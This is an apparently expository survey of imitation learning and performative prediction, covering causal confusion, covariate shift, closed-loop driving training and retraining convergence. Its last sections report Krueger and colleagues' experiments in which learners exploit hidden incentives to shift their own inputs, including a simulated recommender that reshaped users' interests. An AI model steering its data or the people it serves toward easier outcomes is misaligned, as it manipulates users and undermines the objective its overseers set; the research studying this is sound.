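De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, attribute such failures to *causal misidentification*, in which the policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as the cause of that action. In their example, a lamp on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes. If the network's input images include the dashboard, it can predict braking from the lamp without using the pedestrian in the road. Masking the dashboard forces the network to use the pedestrian, and it drives better.

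De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's inputs in five standard tasks, including the video game Pong. Control policies received noise or the original images instead. Policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the controls, or never matched them. In Pong, they had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored lower in play. De Haan and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who used a driving simulator based on Grand Theft Auto V. A cloned driver that saw its past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't, but it covered 46% less distance and needed more than twice as many interventions.

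Their remedy is to find out which inputs cause the expert's actions. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. They trained one network that could act with any set of inputs hidden, ran it with different sets hidden, and used the total reward of each run to estimate which inputs helped. On two simple control tasks, this identified the right inputs after tens of runs. In a variant, they asked the expert about selected states instead of using rewards. This needed far fewer queries than DAgger on those two tasks but didn't work on the video games.

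### The reply

Spencer and colleagues agree that policies come to rely on their past actions but reject the causal diagnosis. They attribute the failures to *covariate shift*, a change in how often different inputs occur while the right answer for each input stays the same. In these cases, the policy's own actions cause the shift.

Their argument turns on what the learner can observe. A *confounder* is a common cause of two things that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. De Haan and colleagues had named the previous state and action as the confounder of the current state and the expert's current action. But a hidden confounder would make

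$$P(a_t\mid \mathrm{do}(s_t))\;\ne\;P(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(s_t)$ means that an experimenter sets the state by hand instead of waiting for it to occur. Spencer and colleagues found no such difference in the experiments, because all the relevant variables were visible. Cloning would then learn the right behavior from unlimited data that covered every combination of inputs.

In the dashboard lamp example, the informative frames show the lamp on and the road clear. They occur just after the pedestrian has left, when the driver releases the brake. The recordings contain a few of these frames, but getting them wrong adds very little to a policy's average loss. If there is too little data, or the policy class can't fit every frame, training may produce a policy that gets them wrong, even though they matter most once the policy is driving.

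Engineers should remove the lamp from the inputs if it is a false cause, but if the trouble is covariate shift, they can keep it and train with more weight on the situations the policy gets into. Removing an input isn't always possible. Codevilla and colleagues' network needed the speed reading to control acceleration and braking, so they made a second part of the network predict speed from the camera image, so that the network would rely less on the reading. On empty streets in the new town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90%, but some cars still stalled.

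*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the case in which the previous action is the misleading cue. Its method learns from recordings alone and removes information about the previous action from the network's internal representation. Spencer and colleagues see support for their own view in the paper's experiments, where a similar network without the removal step already matched DAgger on many of the tasks. This suggests that the plain cloning baseline had suffered from a poor choice of network.

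### When the expert knows more than the learner

Spencer and colleagues concede that de Haan and colleagues are right if there is a hidden confounder. Cloning can then fail even with unlimited data.

Suppose drivers hear on the radio which of two lanes is closed ahead, but the recordings of their driving contain no sound. Every recorded driver in the left lane knows that it is open. A policy cloned from these recordings picks a lane at random, and if it picks the left, it then treats its position as evidence that left is correct. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) explains that this latching occurs because the learner interprets its own past actions as if an informed expert had chosen them. Training on the learner's own runs corrects the mistake, because in those runs its first choice of lane carries no information about the closure. The learner can then use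 the rest of the history, such as warning signs along the road, to work out which lane is open.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, consider the problem unsolved under either name, because nobody has shown that a fix for one case transfers to another. They studied a large robot model with fixed weights and a small network that learns from human takeovers to correct the large model's actions. The small network is trained to predict the human's action minus the large model's action. If it receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action and learn the human's from scratch. They prove that the learning problem is then equivalent to plain cloning, regardless of the amount of data. When the small network did not receive that input, two hours of human data raised success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10%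 to 53%.

### Three regimes

To explain why cloning fails on some problems and not on others, Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes. They assume unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the policy class. Let $C$ be a number such that no state is more than $C$ times as common in the learner's runs as in the expert's:

$$d_\pi(s)\;\le\;C\,d_{\pi^*}(s)\qquad\text{for every state } s .$$

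| Regime | Policy class contains the expert | Expert visits every state the learner reaches | Extra cost of cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Zero |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, with a finite $C$ | At most $\min(TCu\varepsilon,\;T^2\varepsilon)$ |
| Hard | No | No, so $C$ is infinite | At most $T^2\varepsilon$ |

The middle bound holds because no state is more than $C$ times as common for the learner as for the expert, so the learner's error on its own states is at most $C\varepsilon$. A policy with a known error on its own states is guaranteed a bound of $uT$ times that error, which here gives $TCu\varepsilon$. The quadratic theorem's limit, $T^2\varepsilon$, also applies, so the smaller of the two is the tighter bound.

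Suppose a car's policy has a training error of 0.001, a trip takes 100 decisions and the recovery cost is 3. The human driver wanders a little, so off-center views make up 1% of the driver's frames and 5% of the policy's, with the same mix of off-center views in both. Then $C=5$, and the extra cost is at most $100\times5\times3\times0.001=1.5$, compared with 10 from the quadratic theorem. If the driver had never been off center, $C$ would be infinite and the limit would stay at 10.

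The limit improves because training error now includes mistakes in recovery. A policy that never steered back would be wrong on all the driver's off-center frames, so its training error would be at least 0.01, ten times the assumed figure. The improvement disappears once $C$ reaches $T/u$, about 33 in this example. Engineers also can't know $C$ before training, because it depends on where the trained policy drives.

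### A simulator instead of new labels

In the middle regime the recordings already contain the right action for every kind of state the learner reaches, though some of these states are rare. Spencer and colleagues therefore propose to keep the old recordings and change their weights. Their method, ALICE (short for "Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts"), needs a simulator but no further answers from the expert:

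1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the states it visits.
2. For each state in the expert's recordings, estimate how much more common it is in the policy's runs than in the expert's.
3. Multiply the loss on that state by this ratio.
4. Train a new policy on the weighted losses from all rounds so far, and repeat.

In the example above, off-center frames would get a weight of 5 and centered frames a weight of 0.96. If the policy class can't fit both well, training would then favor the off-center frames.

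If $\varepsilon$ is the weighted error and $\gamma$ is the average error in the estimated ratios, the extra cost is at most $Tu(\varepsilon+\gamma)$, which no longer contains $C$. This $\varepsilon$ may be larger than the ordinary training error because the weights emphasize the states where the policy does badly. The ratios are also hard to estimate. In practice, Spencer and colleagues raise them to a power between 0 and 1 to keep a few huge weights from dominating.

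Another version of ALICE uses the simulator to choose actions that lead to states like the expert's next states. It doesn't need a finite $C$, but the learner must always be able to return to the expert's distribution in one step. If recovery takes $k$ steps, this version's loss can again grow as $T^2\varepsilon$, while DAgger's grows as $kT\varepsilon$. Weighting the recordings also can't help with a state they don't contain.

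### Why the benchmarks looked easy

Spencer and colleagues then ran plain cloning on the usual benchmarks, with 25 expert runs per task. The experts were neural networks trained by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error with rewards. The table shows the average total reward on five of the tasks, where higher is better.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | Cloning with the previous action as an input |
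|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| MountainCar (drive a weak car up a hill) | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| HalfCheetah (run on two legs) | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Walker2d (walk on two legs) | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
| Ant (walk on four legs) | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |

Cloning nearly matched the expert on most tasks. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime, where the learner sees everything the expert sees and a large enough network can represent the expert's policy. Real driving has neither advantage, since a human driver uses information that the cameras don't capture.

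As the last column shows, seeing the previous action did no harm on MountainCar, one of the tasks where de Haan and colleagues had found that it did. Spencer and colleagues attribute the difference to better optimization and different networks. On Walker2d and Ant, the average fell when the previous action was visible, but results varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance.

Cloning did so well on these benchmarks that they couldn't test whether ALICE improves on it, and the paper reports no results for ALICE. The argument for weighting old recordings therefore depends on the theorems. Spencer and colleagues asked for harder benchmarks that measure how much a learner disagrees with the expert in the states the learner itself reaches, and compare it with well-tuned cloning and DAgger.

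### Driving policies trained on their own driving

Developers of driving systems have since moved toward *closed-loop* training, in which the policy learns from its own driving in a simulator. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance system openpilot, did this with two simulators built from recordings of real driving. One warps recorded images to show the view from a new position, and the other is a neural network that generates video.

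A second model, which is also given a later moment of the recorded drive, supplies the correct actions. It predicts a path from the simulated car's position back to where the human driver went. As in ALICE, old recordings and a simulator replace an expert who can be asked for the correct action.

| Training | Error on held-out drives | Settled in the lane | Completed a lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
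| Recordings only | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Own driving, warped images | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Own driving, generated video | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The policy with the lowest held-out error again drove the worst. The other two steered real cars for 500 users on about 87,000 trips, with a conventional cruise control handling the speed. The simulator also introduced a new misleading cue, because its warped images had more visible flaws the further the car was from its recorded position. The policy learned to steer by these flaws. Goff and colleagues countered this by adding noise that limited how much information the vision network could pass on.

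*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human expert with a smaller network that learned to drive by reinforcement learning in a simulator without images, using only maps and the positions of other vehicles. This teacher then labeled the states that camera-based policies reached in a more realistic simulator, as the expert does in DAgger. The table compares this method with further cloning on the same scenes for two existing policies, LTFv6 and VaVAM. The driving score runs from 0 to 100, and the error is the average distance from the human driver's path over three seconds.

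| Training | LTFv6 score | LTFv6 error | VaVAM score | VaVAM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 26.5 | 4.34 m | 3.9 | 6.78 m |
| Further cloning | 12.8 | 0.60 m | 25.2 | 4.43 m |
| Teacher's labels on the policy's own states | 41.8 | 1.67 m | 37.1 | 6.20 m |

Further cloning brought LTFv6 much closer to the human path but halved its driving score. VaVAM gained 21 points from cloning alone, probably because it had never seen this simulator's images or scenes, which is an external shift. Training VaVAM on states it reached itself added another 12 points.

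In a separate test with a simpler simulator, this method needed about 6,800 simulated drives to reach 95% of the teacher's score, while direct reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million. Training the teacher took 22 million drives, but those drives didn't require rendering images, and one teacher can help train many policies.

VaVAM doesn't receive the car's speed as an input, so it can't learn to stay still merely because the speed is zero. But without that input, it planned paths on fast roads that were too slow for the car's current speed, and the software that turns plans into steering and braking made the car swerve. Limiting the combined braking and turning forces in that software raised the retrained VaVAM's score from 37.1 to 50.6, a larger gain than it had made from training on its own states instead of the human driver's.

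## 2020 to 2026: why bounds for a fixed target do not cover a policy that makes its own

The developers of those driving systems tested a policy by letting it drive, even if only in a simulator. It would help to know beforehand how much worse a policy will do in the states it reaches itself than in the recorded ones. *Domain adaptation*, the study of models trained on one distribution and used on another, has bounds on this kind of gap, but they treat the second distribution as fixed.

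### A bound for a fixed target

In domain adaptation, the training data come from a *source* distribution $P$ and the model works on a *target* distribution $Q$. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that a model's target error is at most its source error, plus a divergence between the two distributions, plus the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class achieves:

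$$\mathrm{err}_Q(\pi)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_P(\pi)+\Delta(P,Q)+\lambda .$$

Any two models in the class disagree with each other at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target. The divergence $\Delta$ is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of models, so it is never larger than the total variation distance.

To prove the bound, let $\pi'$ be the model with the lowest joint error. On the target, $\pi$ can be wrong only where $\pi'$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most $\Delta$ more often on the target than on the source, and on the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and $\Delta$ gives the bound.

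Engineers who trained a car in July can use this bound to prepare for January. They can photograph winter roads and estimate $\Delta$ without labeling the photographs, because $\Delta$ depends only on whether models disagree. If $\Delta$ is large, they can look for image features that change less between the seasons. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the target, so people often assume that $\lambda$ is small.

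### The same inequality with a moving target

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, study classifiers whose subjects react to them. In one of their examples, a loan applicant has $40,000 of debt and $20,000 in savings. The lender's formula penalizes debt twice as heavily as it rewards savings, so the applicant uses all the savings to pay down the debt. The lender then must judge applicants who look different from those in its training data. Chen and colleagues define a model's *induced risk* as its error on the distribution that its own deployment produces.

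For a policy, the induced risk is its error on its own states. Chen and colleagues prove that the 2010 inequality still holds when the induced distribution is the target. With $d_{\pi^*}$ as the source and $d_\pi$ as the target, it becomes

$$\mathrm{err}_{d_\pi}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_{d_{\pi^*}}(\pi)+\Delta(d_{\pi^*},d_\pi)+\lambda_\pi .$$

The old proof still works because it applies to one policy and one target at a time and does not depend on where the target came from.

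In the three-state fork example, the inequality holds with equality. With $T=100$ and a training error of 0.001, the learner takes the wrong branch in one run out of ten and so spends 9.9% of its time in $s_2$, which the expert never visits. Suppose the class contains the expert and a policy that differs from the expert only in $s_2$. Then $\lambda_\pi=0$ and $\Delta=0.099$, so the bound is $0.001+0.099=0.1$, which matches the learner's 10% error rate on its own steps. Only the 0.001 can be measured from the recordings. The other 99% of the bound is the time spent in $s_2$, which nobody knows before the learner runs.

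With a fixed target, $\Delta$ is one number for the whole class, so engineers can estimate it once and compare policies by source error alone. When the target is $d_\pi$, every policy has its own $\Delta$ and $\lambda$, so two policies with the same source error can have very different bounds. Estimating these quantities also requires target samples, which don't exist until the policy has been in control. By then, an expert willing to label the new states can measure the policy's error directly, so the bound is of little use.

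The bound doesn't work as a training objective either. Adjusting a policy to lower its estimated $\Delta$ also changes the states it reaches, which changes the target, so the estimate no longer applies.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one generally can't compute the induced distribution without deploying the model. They suggest assuming a rule for how people will respond. For instance, one could assume that applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that nobody can raise a score by more than $B$. With some further assumptions about how often attempts succeed, the classifier that was best on the old data has an induced risk at most $\sqrt{2BE/3}$ above the lowest possible, where $E$ is the error on the old data of the classifier with the lowest induced risk. For $B=0.06$ and $E=4\%$, the gap is at most four percentage points. The bound may not hold if people respond differently.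 For a car, the equivalent would be a simulator that models how the vehicle and the road react to steering.

### A divergence made of earlier errors

In the winter example, $\Delta$ depends on the weather, but for a policy it depends on the policy's own mistakes, and we can work out that dependence step by step.

Let $\delta_t$ be the total variation distance between $d_\pi^t$ and $d_{\pi^*}^t$, the learner's and the expert's states at step $t$. Both start from the same states, so $\delta_1=0$. To get from one step to the next, first imagine that the learner acts in both sets of states. Applying the same policy and the same dynamics to two distributions can't increase the distance between them, so it is still at most $\delta_t$. Now let the expert act in its own states instead. There the two would choose different actions with probability $\varepsilon_t$, so the switch adds at most $\varepsilon_t$.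 Therefore

$$\delta_{t+1}\;\le\;\delta_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \delta_t\;\le\;\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

(The first-mistake proof gives the same limit, since the two runs coincide until the learner's first error.)

If the class contains the expert, $\lambda_\pi$ is zero. The adaptation bound at step $t$ then limits the learner's error on its own states to $\varepsilon_t+\delta_t$, which is at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_t$. With the same error $\varepsilon$ at every step, the total over the run is

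$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}t\,\varepsilon\;=\;\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

This is the finer sum from the proof of the quadratic theorem. For the shadow-shy car it came to 5.05 disagreements per trip, which the adaptation bound splits into 0.1 of source error and 4.95 of divergence. The adaptation bound adds nothing to the quadratic theorem, because its divergence term is the training error multiplied by the time it has had to spread.

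The limit is lower if the car tends to return to its usual states. Suppose each step of the learner's driving multiplies the distance between any two state distributions by at most $c<1$. Then $\delta_{t+1}\le c\,\delta_t+\varepsilon$, and $\delta_t$ never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-c)$. With $c=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, it stays below 0.01, and the limit for 100 steps falls from 5.05 to 1.1. But $c$ depends on how the car moves when the learner drives, so it can't be determined from recordings of the expert either.

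### Stable and optimal models

Engineers who can't bound a policy's error in advance can still run it, retrain it on the resulting data and run it again, as in DAgger. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) analyzes when such a process converges. In the paper, a prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

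They write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. The model's average loss on that distribution is its *performative risk*, which generalizes the induced risk to any loss function. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. The optimal and stable models can differ.

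A numerical version of their coin example shows why. Coin A favors heads, and coin B favors tails by the same amount. The model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta$ for coin A and $\tfrac12-\theta$ for coin B. A stronger prediction raises the chance of the outcome it favors, so the true chance of heads for coin A is $0.7+0.2\,\theta$. The stable model has $\theta=0.25$ and predicts 75% for coin A, which matches the true chance. The optimal model has $\theta=\tfrac13$ and predicts 83% when the true chance is 77%, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Exaggerating the odds makes the coins more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccurate odds add to it.

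Retraining converges to the stable model here, $\theta=0.25$. Starting from $\theta=0.2$, which would be the right answer if predictions had no influence, successive rounds give 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496. Each round reduces the distance to 0.25 to a fifth of what it was.

In general, convergence depends on three numbers:

- $r$ is how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this by the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
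- $\beta$ is how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit.
- $\alpha$ is the least curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\rho=r\beta/\alpha$. If $\rho<1$, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. A strongly curved loss keeps the best model from moving much when the data change, so $\rho$ falls with the curvature and rises with the strength of the data's response to the model. Without curvature, retraining can alternate between two extremes forever, however weak the response is.

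Retraining may never settle when people respond abruptly to a forecast. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, an app publishes the probability that a road will be jammed. If the forecast is at least one half, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. If it is lower, they all take the road and jam it. A forecast of 1 therefore leads to a clear road, so retraining changes the forecast to 0, which leads to a jam and a new forecast of 1. No stable forecast exists, and retraining on the latest outcome gives a squared error of 1 every time. The optimal forecast is one half, with a squared error of a quarter.

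Even when retraining converges, the resulting model is guaranteed to be near the optimal one only if the response is weak. The distance between them is at most $2Lr/\alpha$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes as the data change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers. The data a stable model produces give no reason to replace it, although a better model may exist.

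For a policy, the horizon $T$ matters again because $r$ can depend on it. If two policies disagree once in a thousand steps, their state distributions can move apart by another thousandth at every step, by the same argument as for $\delta_t$. So $r$ can grow in proportion to $T$, and $\rho$ with it, unless the effects of mistakes die out. A condition that holds easily for a single prediction may then fail for a long drive.

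### The newest data or all of it

Perdomo and colleagues retrain on only the latest data, whereas DAgger trains on all the data collected so far. Cheng and Boots had already analyzed DAgger in 2018, and the example in which its policies grew from 1 to 220 comes from that work. Their main result concerns a *stability constant*, which is how much the slope of the training loss shifts when the deployed policy changes, divided by the curvature of the loss. This is the same kind of ratio as $\rho$, so $\rho$ can stand for it too.

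Cheng and Boots prove that if $\rho<1$, the policies converge, and the last policy's loss after $N$ rounds exceeds a small constant by at most a multiple of $N^{2(\rho-1)}$. For the states that any single policy visits, some policy in the class has a loss no larger than this constant. DAgger's original guarantee covered only the best policy in the sequence, so this result supports the common practice of returning the last one. If $\rho>1$, the policies can get worse without limit on some problems.

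The threshold is therefore 1 for both procedures in the worst case, but they behave differently from each other below and above it. In the simplest example, the model is a single number, the stable model is 0, and data from a deployed model $x$ have mean $ax$. The table lists the first five models when training starts at 1.

| Response $a$ | Training on the latest data | Training on all data so far |
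|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.063 | 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.313, 0.273 |
| 10 | 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 1, 10, 55, 220, 715 |
| −2 | 1, −2, 4, −8, 16 | 1, −2, 1, 0, 0 |

When the response is mild, retraining on only the latest data brings the model below 0.001 after ten rounds, while retraining on all the data takes more than 300,000. When the response is strong and in the same direction, both procedures diverge, though the old data slow the growth. In the last row, the response is in the opposite direction and twice as large as the change that caused it. With all the data, the model still settles at 0, because the old data cancel the swings.

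Old data also help with the traffic forecast. An app that publishes the average of all outcomes so far would go from 1 to 0 and then to ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, closing in on one half, the optimal forecast. (These examples have no random noise. With few runs per round, keeping old data also averages out chance.)

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that the convergence rate for training on only the latest data can't be improved without further assumptions, because in some problems the distance shrinks by exactly the factor $\rho$ per round. The paper also reports that averaging the data from the last two rounds raises the threshold from 1 to about 1.155, under a somewhat different measure of the response. It calls this improvement modest, and averaging more than two rounds has not yet raised the threshold further.

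If $\rho$ is too large, engineers can try to lower it. Cheng and Boots consider letting the expert take each action with a fixed probability $q$ during data collection, a constant version of DAgger's $\beta_i$. Their analysis counts any run in which the learner acts even once as fully affected by the learner, so $\rho$ shrinks only by the factor $1-q^T$. For $\rho=2$ and $T=100$, the expert would have to take more than 99.3% of the actions to bring $\rho$ below 1, and at that rate the guarantee for the learner becomes vacuous.

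Their other, more practical remedy adds the loss on the expert's own demonstrations to the training objective with some weight $w$, which increases the curvature and divides $\rho$ by $1+w$. For $\rho=2$, any weight above 1 is enough to bring it below 1. However, the guaranteed loss can grow by a factor of $1+w$. The reduction in $\rho$ is a reason to keep the original demonstrations in the training set even when there is plenty of newer data.

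### Strong influence and missing answers

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when a model's influence is far above the threshold. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. Suppose a video's quality accounts for one minute of watch time and its display adds twice the predicted time. Starting from a prediction of 0, repeated retraining gives predictions of 1, 3, 7 and 15 minutes, and they keep growing without limit.

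Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions. With a penalty of strength 4, each new prediction is a fifth of what it would have been, so the sequence becomes 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and approaches ⅓. A video with twice the quality approaches ⅔. If predictions raise watch time with strength $b$, any penalty above $b-1$ makes retraining converge. The resulting predictions rank the videos by quality if $b$ is the same for all of them, but the ranking can be wrong if $b$ varies. With the same penalty of 4, a video whose quality is worth one minute and whose $b$ is 3.5 ends up at 0.67, ahead of a video worth two minutes whose $b$ is 0, which ends up at 0.4.

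The predictions are also far too low. People watch the first video for 1.67 minutes, five times the predicted ⅓ of a minute. This is harmless for a platform that only needs to rank videos, but a car that steered a fifth as far as it should on a bend would leave the road. Hardt shows how to correct the predictions in his model. The first two changes in the prediction are 0.2 and 0.08, and their ratio of 0.4, multiplied by 5, gives the influence of 2. One can then calculate the quality from the influence.

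In Hardt's analysis, the model can also change how often each kind of input occurs. This doesn't affect the result because, with unlimited data and no restriction on the class of models, the best prediction for an input doesn't depend on how common that input is. But he assumes that deployment never makes a kind of input appear or disappear altogether. Behavioral cloning violates this assumption when the car reaches positions that aren't in the recordings.

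Retraining also assumes that new data comes with the right answers, but a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of how this can mislead retraining. Nine tenths of the population belong to one group and a tenth to another, and everyone has the favorable label, which for loans means that everyone would repay. The model has one parameter, which can only raise the smaller group's score and lower the larger group's score by the same amount. Once the parameter is above zero, only the smaller group gets loans. All of them repay, so retraining raises the parameter as far as it will go. If everyone's repayments were observed, the best value would be zero, and everyone would get a loan.

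The whole error in this example arises because the model determines which labels the lender sees; nobody reacts to the model. HG-DAgger has a similar gap, because a mistake the person overlooks never gets a label. Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the rejected applicants in the training set and assuming the worst about them within a plausible range of repayment rates. They prove that retraining then stays within a limited distance of the stable model, and that this distance shrinks as the range narrows.

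### When the right answers shift too

Deployment can also change how often each answer is right. For this case, Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds for every model. Compare the mix of right answers before and after deployment by total variation distance, and do the same for the mix of the model's outputs. Then

$$\max\big(\text{source error},\ \text{induced risk}\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(\text{shift in right answers}-\text{shift in outputs}\big).$$

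If the share of applicants who would repay rises by 20 percentage points and the share that the model approves rises by only 5, the model is wrong about at least 7.5% of applicants either before or after the change. A model that made no errors would approve exactly the share who would repay, so both shares would rise by the same amount.

The shadow-shy car's four steps provide another test, where the question at each frame is whether to steer left. The right answer is no on all four of the expert's frames and yes on three of the learner's four. The learner never steers left on either set. The shift in right answers is therefore 3/4 and the shift in outputs is 0, so the learner's error rate must be at least 3/8 on one of the two sets. On its own frames, it is 3/4.

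Computing this bound for the car required knowing where the car went. Chen and colleagues also give a version that uses the shift in inputs instead of the shift in outputs, and write that one can compute it without deploying the classifier. But both shifts in this version compare the source distribution with the induced one, so it has the same problem as the upper bound unless one makes an assumption about how people respond.

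*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) adds limited data to the problem. A model trains on a sample of $n$ people, at most $m$ of whom change in response to its predictions each time. It then has to work for the whole population, which may also react. The bounds on the extra error include the usual term for sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and a term for the response, which increases with $m/n$. As the sample grows, the bounds approach zero only if $m/n$ does too.

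The response term also depends on how many times the model is retrained on the changing sample. The term grows exponentially with the number of retrainings if the data and the model respond strongly to each other, and levels off if both responses are weak. In the worst case that the bounds allow for, people in the sample behave as predicted and everyone else does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the sample while its errors on everyone else grow.

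Records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012 illustrate the size of these terms. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, about 3%. Because no historical predictions were available, the paper treats these changes as the response to a model that assigns job training. Under that assumption, with 95% confidence, the model's loss on the population would exceed its loss on the changed sample by at most 0.30. Guessing 50% for everyone, by comparison, has a loss of 0.69. As with the policy on the fork, the response accounts for nearly all of the 0.30 limit, 0.29, and chance in the original data accounts for the other 0.01.

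Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the original model has the tightest guarantee and that the later data are best used to estimate how many people react. Following that conclusion in the 2011 kart game would have meant keeping the cloned policy and rejecting its much better successors. The bound covers any response of a given size, including one that misleads the learner, so it does not account for what the learner gains from labels in states it will meet again.

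### Learners that gain from the shift

Up to this point, a shift in the data has mostly made the learner's task harder. The optimal coin model was an exception, since it lowered its error by making the coins more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways to achieve a low performative risk. Let $\phi$ be the model now in use and $\theta$ a possible replacement. Then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\phi))}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\phi))}_{\text{steering}} .$$

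*Learning* reduces the error on the existing data, while *steering* moves the data to where the error is lower. Replacing the stable coin model with the optimal one raises the error on the existing data from 0.188 to 0.194, but steering lowers the error by 0.011, to 0.183.

For an imitator, steering would mean moving to states where the expert is easy to copy. The car that has driven off a cliff and matches the expert by holding the wheel straight is an extreme case. Behavioral cloning doesn't reward this, because its loss doesn't depend on where the policy's actions lead. DAgger's training step doesn't either, since it fits each policy to states already in the dataset. But if engineers choose among the finished policies by how often each disagrees with the expert on its own runs, they may favor one that gets into easy states.

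In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built two small tests to find out when learners start to exploit this kind of opportunity. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as if it weren't there, and *revealed* if the learner would act on it after enough training. They wanted to know whether changing the training method could reveal an incentive while the loss or reward stayed the same.

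In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both are zero on average, so it should learn to predict zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops being random at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. A learner that minimizes only its current error should not be affected by that later reduction.

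In the second test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows its reward.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always increases the immediate reward by ½ but reduces the reward at the next step by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates, which would mean it acts on an incentive to influence its own future situation.

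### Selection among many learners

Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a widely used way to tune a learner's settings. It trains many copies side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed, and they failed more often when replacements were more frequent.

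Each copy still trained only on its immediate reward, but selection compared the copies after their earlier moves had begun to affect their rewards. A learner that switches from cooperating to defecting earns ½ once and −½ at every step afterwards, while steady cooperators keep earning 0. The defector soon falls behind, and cooperators replace it. In the prediction task, learners that happen to predict above 0.5 have a lower total error if the other number's variance is large enough, so selection favors them too.

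Other methods besides population-based training also failed. When Krueger and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning method to choose the copies' parameters, cooperation appeared again, as long as the method added up rewards over more than one step. Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, failed in 10 of 30 runs even without any selection among copies. A Q-learner that rarely changes its move mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −½, so it can overestimate the value of cooperation. These runs began from a specially chosen memory and starting state. Without them, the Q-learner always ended up defecting.

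The paper proposes *context swapping* as a remedy. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's move goes to the next learner in that copy. A cooperator then raises its rivals' scores and gains no advantage in selection. In both tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with replacements at every step, in which up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. All the Q-learners passed with it.

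### The recommender

The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a user would click and chose one for the top of the page. Showing a user an article increased that user type's interest in that type of article. Users who were more interested in the top article also became more likely to return, so the recommendations changed both what users liked and who visited. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality.

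They ran it 20 times with a population of 20 networks, with and without selection for accuracy. Selection made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of visitors change faster. Within a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

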